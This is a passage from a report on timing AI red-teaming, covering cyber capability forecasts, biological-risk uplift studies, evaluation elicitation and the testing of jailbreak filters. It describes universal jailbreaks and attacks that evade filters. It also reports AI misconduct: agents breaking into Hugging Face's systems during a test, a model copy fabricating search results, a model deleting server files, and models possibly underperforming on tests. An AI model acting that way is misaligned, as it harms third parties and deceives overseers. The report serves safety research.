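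The same documents give some idea of $d$. OpenAI based its August announcement on internal evaluations from the previous few days and had reached its conclusion only the night before. So a company that is already testing can notice a likely crossing within days, at least if its tests are hard enough. Testing only at release is riskier, because a newer version of the same model can be more capable. After AISI had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer version, which completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. Some developers' rules instead tie retesting to growth in training computation (see *Rules that decide when a model must be tested*).

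All these dates depend on OpenAI's judgement of its own models, and OpenAI assigned the first High as a precaution. Irregular, an outside security company that checked the Critical rating, wrote in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it had not seen successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts, however, had seen Astra break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. The two groups may simply have used different targets. Still, another evaluator might have chosen a later date than September 2026, when OpenAI became convinced.

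### Forecasts that kept getting shorter

AISI tracks cyber capability with a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's danger threshold. It records or estimates how long a human expert takes to do each of a set of self-contained hacking tasks, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. This length is the model's time horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models' results to find how many months the horizon takes to double.

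In November 2025, AISI estimated that the doubling time for autonomous AI cyber capability was 8 months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results marked a faster trend or a one-off jump.

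The revision makes a big difference to $T$. If the horizon doubles every $D$ months, then growing from $H_0$ to $H_1$ takes

$$T = D \log_2\frac{H_1}{H_0}$$

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 minutes and the dangerous level is eight hours. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or about 4.9 doublings, which take 39 months at the first rate and 23 at the second. The correction therefore removes 16 months, nearly as long as the build in the example above. A developer that had planned to start in month 21 would have only two months left at the second rate.

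The new rate isn't precise either. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. For nearly two thirds of all the tasks, AISI relies on experts' guesses of how long they would take. The curve is also based on only a few models, although the estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of them is left out. AISI calls the curve an imperfect model and does not offer it as a prediction.

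AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) so that it can compare models over time, but the limit makes the models look weaker than they are. Even under this limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

AISI's most direct forecast was also wrong. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, as its hardest hacking test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, it announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never solved it. AISI's chief executive told the Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks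 UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had been raising its forecasts throughout the year, but progress was still faster than it predicted, as the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare reported in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

The test was easier than AISI intended, which may explain part of the surprise. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main limitations. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and nobody was defending the network. Real companies tend to rely on cloud services that the simulation lacked. The result therefore doesn't show that these models can break into any well-run company. It is better evidence about forecasting,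 because an institute with early access to the models and years of experience misjudged how long its test would last.

### How long it takes to build tests and safeguards

Good figures for $B$ are harder to find, since organisations announce a test when they finish it and rarely say when they started. The British government set up AISI in 2023. Roughly two years later, AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model can copy itself and keep itself running (April 2025), and tools for containing AI agents safely during tests (August 2025). But AISI had usable tests much sooner, since it studied more than 30 advanced systems in about its first two years.

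Zero Energy is a better measure of how long a test takes to build. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped. By then AISI had been measuring AI's cyber capabilities for more than three years, according to its statement quoted in Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*. One hard test therefore took an experienced organisation with good partners five months. A new team would also need time to hire people and learn the work.

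Models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. This showed that the new models could do something GPT-5.6 Sol could not, but the test can't measure how much better the next model is, so AISI needs another. The mathematical model above doesn't account for this, because it treats $B$ as a job that a developer finishes once. If tests stop being useful in less time than they take to build, a developer that starts early will still never be fully prepared, though it will at least have people who know how to build the next test.

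Rough tests can be ready much sooner than polished ones. Barnes's team had a workable way of testing for autonomous replication before GPT-4's release in March 2023, about two years before AISI published RepliBench on the same danger. The early method relied heavily on people to stand in for missing tools and judge the results. How long $B$ is therefore depends on what the test is for. A rough test may be enough to show that a model is nowhere near the threshold, but a company that wants to release a borderline model needs a more careful one.

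Safeguards take time too, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to extend its own in a hurry. During a cyber test, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (see *Tests that caused harm themselves*). OpenAI was also finding signs that Astra might be Critical. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its research systems, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

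OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It estimated that the wider monitoring would use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models.

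OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" on 7 August to declaring its safeguards sufficient on 1 September. Those 25 days measure how long it took to upgrade a working system, by OpenAI's own account of when the upgrade was good enough. OpenAI had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, and it already had monitoring it could extend and teams attacking the safeguards. The upgrade may suggest that $B$ is short when a company is frightened enough, which would favour waiting, but a company without such a system would presumably have needed much longer.

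### Barnes's case for testing models that fail

In early 2023 Barnes had to explain why anyone should spend months testing models that clearly could not cause a catastrophe. She accepted that the models were safe only because they were not capable enough to be dangerous.

In one example, Barnes's team connected text-davinci-003, then among OpenAI's most capable public models, to a server where it could run commands and start copies of itself to handle parts of a task. They asked it to improve the code it was running on by adding a reminder of how much text it could still take in. The model sensibly told a copy to find the relevant part of the code. The copy's search returned nothing, but it reported that it had found some matches and made up a summary of them. The model also tended to delete all the files on the server, including those it needed to keep running.

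Barnes's team corrected a model's mistakes by hand partly to learn how far it was from succeeding. A model that then finished the task had needed only a few fixes, while one that immediately failed in five new ways had much further to go. Barnes thought that a few years earlier it would hardly have made sense to ask whether a language model could replicate itself. By 2023, testers could say that a model completed the first three steps, failed at the fourth and would have another problem at the tenth.

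This gives a developer rough information about $T$ while the model is still harmless. Knowing that three obstacles remain isn't enough to predict how many months it will take to remove them, and one improvement in training may remove all three. AISI similarly counts how many of the 32 steps of a simulated attack each model completes. A count of successes alone gives less warning. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, with no model in between to show that the change was coming.

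Barnes also had a political reason for starting early. Developers might be more willing to promise precautions at a certain level of capability if they did not expect to reach it soon. Such a promise needs a test that both sides trust, but her team's tests relied on human judgement, which an auditor could skew. She thought the remedy was to write down each human step in as much detail as possible, though this would still leave some room for discretion. If all this worked, she hoped it might delay a dangerous deployment by about a year, at a time when models were capable enough to help with safety research.

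She saw a risk that the simple model above leaves out. A team that works to make models better at dangerous tasks may teach other people how to do it, or give them the idea, and so bring $T$ closer. Her precautions were to keep new techniques private by default and to have a board of less involved people check whether the benefits still outweighed the risks. She also argued that the team's contribution would be small compared with what AI companies and the public were already doing to improve models.

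### If progress is slower than it looks

A forecaster who expects slower progress can accept every measurement above and still doubt that $T$ is short for other dangers. Results on a test with no defenders may be a poor guide to attacks on a defended company. In Irregular's tests, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws (100 per cent against 85) but hardly any better at evading detection (52 against 51). An intruder that defenders can still catch is less dangerous than its other scores suggest. Cyber may also be unusual because a computer can often check whether an attack worked, which makes it easier to train a model on the task, whereas checking a laboratory protocol takes people weeks of work. *What tests of biological risk found while models were weak* covers the record of forecasts for biology.

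If this forecaster is right, the chances of a crossing at 6, 24 and 60 months might be 10, 20 and 70 per cent. With everything else in the model unchanged, starting now would on average avoid 11.4 unprepared months and mean running the programme for 47.4 months. Starting now is then better than having no early programme if $L$ is more than about 4.2 times $c$, compared with 3 times for someone who thinks the three dates equally likely. A much slower forecast raises this threshold only a little, and much less than a carry-over of zero does.

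The forecast matters far more when the alternative to starting now is starting later. On the slow forecast, waiting until month 42 avoids 8.4 unprepared months and requires only 12.6 months of the programme. Starting now is better than waiting only if $L$ is more than about 11.6 times $c$, compared with 4 times for the evenly uncertain developer.

Whether $L$ is that large depends on what would happen if the developer were unprepared. Barnes thought a developer could reasonably spend at least a few per cent of the cost of a big training run on checking whether the model was dangerous. If testing takes 3 per cent of a developer's research budget, and an unprepared developer would have to halt a quarter of its research, then $L$ is about 8 times $c$. In that case, the evenly uncertain developer should start now and the slow forecaster should wait. If an unprepared developer would instead keep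 running the model, and the attacks would harm people outside the company, $L$ could be hundreds of times $c$, and both should start now.

Someone who expects slow progress and decides to wait still has a reason to keep a few people testing. A small team costs much less than the full programme, and it can notice early if a model unexpectedly crosses a dangerous capability threshold. It can also find that the forecast is wrong, as AISI did when its estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7 over one winter.

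## What tests of biological risk found while models were weak

In 2023 and early 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and the American research institute RAND each tested whether language models could help someone carry out a biological attack, and each found that the models gave little or no help. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI no longer ruled out that their newest models could give serious help. The early results are therefore a good case for judging how much a negative result should reassure a developer.

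### Anthropic's forecast of 2023

In the six months to July 2023, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information from Anthropic's model. They learned how to question it and jailbreak it, or get past its refusals. They used a secure version without the monitoring that Anthropic applied to its public products. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) gives only general findings because Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish.

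The model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level information. This was rare in most of the areas the experts tried but common in some. Larger models did better, and Anthropic expected access to tools to help them further. It concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker who otherwise had only the internet, and could help the attacker do some tasks that would otherwise be impossible for them. Anthropic judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and worried that the risks could become real within two to three years, rather than five or more.

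Anthropic called this "our window to evaluate nascent risks and mitigate them before they become acute", which is nearly the whole argument for early red teaming. The project also produced safeguards, which Anthropic put into its public model. Changes in training made the model better at distinguishing harmful uses of biology from harmless ones, and filters made it harder to collect the series of expert-level answers an attacker would need.

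Outsiders had little way to assess the forecast. Anthropic published no scores and reported no comparison with people who had only the internet, so "small" rested on experts' impressions. Anthropic listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run.

### Two controlled studies from January 2024

RAND and OpenAI published comparisons of this kind six months later. In RAND's study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked twelve teams of three to plan an attack on behalf of a fictional group. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models available in mid-2023. Each team had seven weeks, and each person could work at most 80 hours. Eight experts then scored the written plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility, and the researchers combined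 the two scores.

The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the teams without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 64 per cent of the time. The judges found serious flaws in every plan.

The study had only twelve teams, so it is weak evidence of no effect. The published scores imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. The best of the four internet-only teams beat that group's average by the same 0.8 points. The study therefore makes a very large benefit from these models unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

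Three extra teams showed how much the result depended on the people. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they came last and third from last of all fifteen despite having a model. The third consisted of people skilled at jailbreaking and got the highest score. Mouton and colleagues checked its chat logs and found that the score came mainly from the team's own reading, with little help from the model. Fewer experts judged this team's plan, and they skipped a round of discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. In a study this small, one unusually good or bad team can easily outweigh the effect of a model.

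One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet, so the study partly tested that model's refusals. Mouton and colleagues said they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) avoided some of these problems. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. Outside specialists graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model.

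Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift". The biologists may have gained more because their version of GPT-4 answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students used the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. Neither version had tools such as web browsing.

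Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers who test many differences will find some that look convincing by luck, so the usual correction requires stronger evidence for each one. OpenAI noted that if it had assessed only total accuracy, it would have needed no correction and the difference would have been significant.

OpenAI argued that such conventions are a poor fit for safety tests because they guard mainly against false alarms, while a missed danger could do far more harm. This seems right, although a developer that treated every small positive difference as a warning would restrict harmless models. OpenAI also admitted that it didn't know how large an effect would have to be to matter.

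Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that policymakers should not treat either study as conclusive and that both were most useful for designing better studies. In medicine, the obvious improvement would be to recruit more people, but OpenAI kept its sample small partly because every repetition exposes a new group of people to sensitive information.

### What happened to the forecast

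On 22 May 2025, 22 months after its forecast, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy requires these safeguards if a model can significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if Anthropic can't establish that the model is well short of that threshold.

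Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tests that stand in for weapons work. Some outside red teamers also found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. The paper adds that Anthropic's evaluations take longer to settle as models get closer to a threshold.

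OpenAI followed in July. Its High threshold for biology is similar. A model reaches it by giving novices with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create biological or chemical threats. ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web for its user, was the first product OpenAI rated High for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice in this way and that the rating was a precaution. OpenAI wrote that it treated GPT-5 the same way, again without definitive evidence.

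On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent beat OpenAI's earlier models but scored below the 42 per cent median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in print, it beat the 80th percentile of experts but not the answers those experts reached together. Seven specialists who each spent three to five hours with the model thought it could considerably help people who had laboratory experience, but they also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI reasoned that although each recent model had improved only a little, several small improvements could together cross the threshold.

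Anthropic's forecast therefore looks accurate on timing, since both decisions came about two years later, at the early end of its range. But Anthropic had predicted that the risks might become real, and in 2025 two companies said only that they could no longer rule them out. Anthropic also judged its own model, so it had some control over whether its forecast came true. OpenAI's decision is partly independent support for the forecast, although both companies consulted the same biosecurity organisation, SecureBio.

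Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that existing models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. RAND published the paper little more than a year after its study of the twelve teams. Brent and McKelvey relied on examples of what models could do, but these can't establish how much better an attacker would do with a model than with the internet alone.

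Both companies had practised on weaker models first. Anthropic tested its new filters on Sonnet 3.7, which didn't need them, by paying outsiders for successful attacks. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it expected to need several rounds of improvement. OpenAI had put early versions of its biology safeguards on models below the High threshold, such as o3. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says this significantly improved the technical systems and fixed problems in how staff reviewed suspicious use.

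According to the same document, most skilled red teamers can't judge whether a biological answer is dangerous, and most biologists don't know how to attack a model, so OpenAI paired them up for its most sophisticated tests. Running such teams is a fairly clear example of what a developer can practise on a model that is still harmless.

This is some of the best evidence that early work pays off, though it supports starting one model early better than it supports starting two years early. The contribution of the 2023 project is harder to judge. Anthropic reported then that filters helped, and filters were central to its stricter protections in 2025, but Anthropic did not say how much the later ones owed to the earlier ones. (*What carries over to stronger models* covers how well they held up.)

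### The laboratory trial

Written plans and answers don't test laboratory work, where much of the difficulty lies. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial to see whether models help with that work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks working without guidance on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known sequence.

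All participants could use the internet. Seventy-seven could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. These included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had placed under stricter safeguards five weeks before the trial began.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference far from statistically significant. The AI group did better on two of the three individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the group without AI. That difference fell just short of significance, but it was larger and significant among people who attended nearly every session.

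Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet-only group completed the step. After seeing the data, they combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If ten people would succeed with the internet alone, about 14 would succeed with AI, but the number could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 26. Active Site, which organised the study, described the results as a positive trend in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

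This is much less than one might expect from the models' written test scores. METR (2026) noted that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Beginners often can't spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, as an expert can. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those using it became less convinced that it did.

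### What the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues chose their sample size assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish the core sequence. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with excellent forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues report the survey's forecasts as 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the AI group.

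Only nine people finished, and with so few successes, chance can easily hide a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, on average 9 or 10 people in the AI group would have finished, compared with 5 in the other group. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size would then have only a 36 per cent chance of finding a significant difference, which statisticians call its power. If AI had tripled the odds, about 13 people in the AI group would have finished, and the trial's power would have been 73 per cent.

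Low power limits what anyone should infer from a negative result. Imagine a reader who thought beforehand that a doubling of the odds and no effect at all were equally likely. The trial would miss a real doubling 64 per cent of the time, and would correctly find nothing about 95 per cent of the time if there were no effect. On hearing only that the result was not significant, the reader should lower the probability of a doubling from 50 per cent to

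$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.64}{0.5 \times 0.64 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.40$$

A trial with 90 per cent power and the same result would have lowered the probability to about 10 per cent. The actual counts are somewhat more informative, because the AI group finished slightly less often, and they lower the probability to roughly 30 per cent. The better results on individual steps then raise it slightly. The trial should make the reader a little less worried about these models.

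A more precise estimate wouldn't settle whether the models had crossed a threshold either, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't define their thresholds with numbers. Anthropic's refers to "significantly" assisting people and OpenAI's to "meaningful" assistance. Someone could reasonably think that 1.4 times is well short of both, or that it is enough to matter when the possible harm is a pandemic.

The internet group's results may be the most useful part of the trial, because they give the next team a realistic completion rate to plan with. Both the organisers and outside experts had greatly overestimated how many beginners would finish. By the standard formula, detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6 per cent completion rate with 90 per cent power takes about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as this trial had. A cheaper option is to measure steps that more people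 reach.

The baseline would also help in judging stronger models. If 30 per cent of similar beginners finished the same tasks with a newer model, that result would be hard to dismiss even without a new internet-only group. The comparison would become less reliable over time, because the public is getting better at using AI and the tools around the models keep improving.

The trial's findings about the models go out of date much faster than its baseline. The newest model tested was already six months old when the results came out in February 2026, and no comparable laboratory trial with models released that year appears to have come out by October. The best public evidence on beginners in a laboratory therefore comes from models considerably weaker than Anthropic's Mythos 5.

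### How poor elicitation produces a false "no"

Even a trial with thousands of participants could give the wrong answer if the participants used the model badly. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never showed the model a picture of their work, though all had received four hours of training in using AI. Poor use doesn't fully explain the result, since people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. But Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because they had not built extra tools around the models.

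Testers inside AI companies can make the same mistake. Stein-Perlman (2025) collected several examples in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Meta reported a success rate of 5 per cent on one set of cyber tests, and other researchers raised it to 100 per cent with better elicitation. The model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests had given it no good grounds for concluding that it was safe. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 on some research tasks where METR had got 0.51 from an older Claude model, though Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable.

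The number of attempts also makes a large difference. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The chance of at least one success is a fair measure for programming, where a user can often check which attempt worked. It is less clearly fair for laboratory work, where each failed attempt may take weeks.

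Most of these mistakes make a model look weaker than it is. The same would happen if a model recognised a test and deliberately did worse on it (see *What carries over to stronger models*). Some errors instead overstate a model's ability. OpenAI noted that ChatGPT agent could look up answers on the web during a test and so get credit for reasoning it hadn't done.

### Whether company reports support their conclusions

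Stein-Perlman's more basic complaint was that companies published strong results and then declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI's o3 did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat experts on the other three, but OpenAI placed it below the High threshold. Google DeepMind ruled out dangerous capabilities in Gemini 2.5 Pro and published results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 4 didn't need the stricter safeguards that Opus 4 received. It pointed out several times that Sonnet 4 was weaker, but that doesn't show Sonnet 4 was weak enough to go without those safeguards.

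He wanted companies to explain how they interpreted their results and what would change their minds, and thought this should be easy. Better elicitation and outside accountability would take more resources.

One person who replied to his post defended the high bar, arguing that existing tests don't require a model to remember things over a long project or learn as it goes, so a model can do very well on them and still be of little practical use. The laboratory trial later gave this argument some support, since models that beat most experts on written tests gave beginners modest help at most. But a company that relies on this argument is admitting that its written tests are a poor guide to real danger, and it should say what evidence it is using instead.

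Anthropic and OpenAI answered some of the criticism in documents from those months. Anthropic explained that Opus 4 had done much better than Sonnet 4 on weapons-related tests and had behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert red teamers, while Sonnet 4's smaller gains did not approach the threshold. But it didn't say what score would have approached it. OpenAI conceded that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" and could not definitively predict real-world misuse.

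Stein-Perlman also doubted that test results would affect companies' decisions much. The releases of Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent are evidence against this, because both companies added safeguards partly in response to test results that fell short of proving danger. They no longer required such proof before adding safeguards, a requirement that leaves the public exposed when a test is inconclusive. If a developer instead adds safeguards whenever a test fails to rule danger out, an inconclusive test costs it money and inconveniences some users. The developer then has a reason to pay for larger and better trials, but also a reason to accept a reassuring result from a trial that didn't elicit the model's full capabilities.

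## What carries over to stronger models

The simple model of when to start assumed that half of a developer's early work would still be useful once a model became dangerous. That share depends heavily on which product of red teaming one has in mind. A team that attacks weak models ends up with

- particular failures and the patches that fix them,
- test sets,
- tools and safeguards, such as filters and automated attackers, and
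- an organisation whose people have done this before.

Patches and test questions lose their value quickly. Safeguards and organisations have a better record, although developers have had to keep rebuilding the safeguards.

### Particular failures and their patches

Developers tend to patch a successful attack once it circulates in public. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues compared the safeguards of four leading models for FAR.AI. They collected attack techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, then rewrote most of them because they expected word-for-word copies to fail. The mechanism behind an attack often works again in a new form, so knowing why an old attack succeeded is more useful on the next model than having a patch for it.

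The same comparison shows that a new model can be more secure in one area without being more secure in others. Experts found ten attacks that worked on most harmful biology requests against xAI's Grok 4.3, but none against its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas (chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats), Grok 4.5 had about as many weaknesses as Grok 4.3, or more. This is consistent with xAI having worked on biology in particular, though the results don't reveal what it changed.

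Some findings about failures stay inside one company, where they can't help anyone else prepare. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes inconsistent reporting channels and confidentiality agreements that keep findings from the public. Even Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, finds that some companies dispute how severe a reported failure is.

### Test sets

A test set is saturated when the best models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. Comparisons with human experts can also stop distinguishing between models. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended questions in 2024 and have since exceeded it by up to 60 per cent. They do up to 90 per cent better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. When every new model beats the experts, "better than an expert"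 no longer helps a developer decide which model needs stronger safeguards.

Testers also have less time and money per model than they would like. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that fast development and rising computing costs were putting pressure on evaluators just as capabilities became harder to measure. So a developer can't count on replacing each test set when it stops being useful.

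A testing procedure can remain useful after its questions become outdated. To test its constitutional classifiers, which are filters, Anthropic compares each answer an attacker obtains with the answer a model without safeguards would give. Under the usual rule, the attack succeeds if the attacker's answer scores at least half as high for harmful detail. Because the comparison is with an unguarded model, the standard rises as models gain knowledge. Anthropic used this procedure on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and again on the much stronger Claude Opus 4, with some changes to the questions and the payments.

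The early trials also exposed faults in the procedure. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in the first trial, the highest-scoring attackers mostly exploited the grading rather than defeating the filters. Another apparent success came from a programming error that let a little text through after a filter had flagged it. It was much better to find these faults while the model was weak.

A test that works for one company may reveal little about another company's model. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models.

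### Anthropic's filters, from prototype to product

After its 2023 biology project found that filters helped, Anthropic first gave ordinary language models written instructions to spot dangerous requests, and had outsiders attack these filters. It then trained models specifically as filters, partly because it could correct their weaknesses more systematically. The training starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A language model generates training examples from the list, so Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the list and retraining the filters.

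In the system Anthropic tested in early 2025, one filter checked the user's request, and another scored the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. Redwood's injury filter did a broadly similar job, but only on short pieces of fiction.

Anthropic opened the prototype to attackers before deploying it publicly. Of the 405 people it invited, 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that gets past the safeguards on the great majority of questions in a field. From usage logs, Anthropic estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attempt, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

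They submitted 113 reports. None contained all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and only nine contained more than six. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

The prototype was too strict to sell, because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version focused on chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7 per cent more computation. It refused over 95 per cent of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14 per cent for the model without filters. These attacks weren't adjusted after failures, as a person's would be, so this result alone was weaker evidence than the first trial.

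In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by filters. The *Constitutional Classifiers* announcement reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The conditions favoured the attackers. They could see immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, whereas it could normally respond to suspicious users and fix weaknesses.

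Three months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter safeguards, for which it needed the filters. It moved its bounty programme to the new model the same day. If it had started work on filters only then, it would presumably have had to either use something like the prototype, which refused nearly half of its users' requests, or delay the release.

Further testing still found 13 serious weaknesses in the original filters over 695,000 queries, according to a January 2026 sequel to *Constitutional Classifiers*. Four were universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each to find. One cause was that the output filter judged answers without seeing the requests. Anthropic replaced the separate input and output filters with a single filter that reads both the request and the answer. Attackers then found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, and the only universal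 jailbreak took 100 hours to find.

The rate of discovery had fallen by about half, but 15 weaknesses are too few to be sure that the new design is stronger. If the two designs were equally strong, the new one would still account for two or fewer of the 15 about a quarter of the time. The later production system did better. Attackers spent over 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, and it flagged only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. Experts outside the bounty programme had broken an intermediate version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

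Anthropic could keep the general design, the method of generating training data and the testing procedure as its models improved. A filter can carry over fairly well because it is separate from the model it protects. Anthropic compared the old design guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the new one guarding Claude Opus 4, reasoning that the whole system's strength depends mainly on the filter.

Attacks that hide their meaning from a filter also tend to make the model behind it less competent. When Anthropic applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. A more capable model might lose less of its ability, so a filter could become less protective even if attackers developed no new methods.

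### Why some models were harder to break

FAR.AI tested four companies' models under the same conditions in July 2026. It ran 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 that experts had put together. It counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one of the five areas.

| Model | Found by random search (1,000 tried) | Found with expert guidance (500 tried) | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
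|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound on what an attacker would have to spend with FAR.AI's tools, not the amount FAR.AI spent. The true cost may be far higher if no such jailbreak exists.

The zeros are also weaker than they look. If a share $p$ of all possible combinations worked, 1,000 independent random draws would all fail with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$. This falls to 5 per cent when

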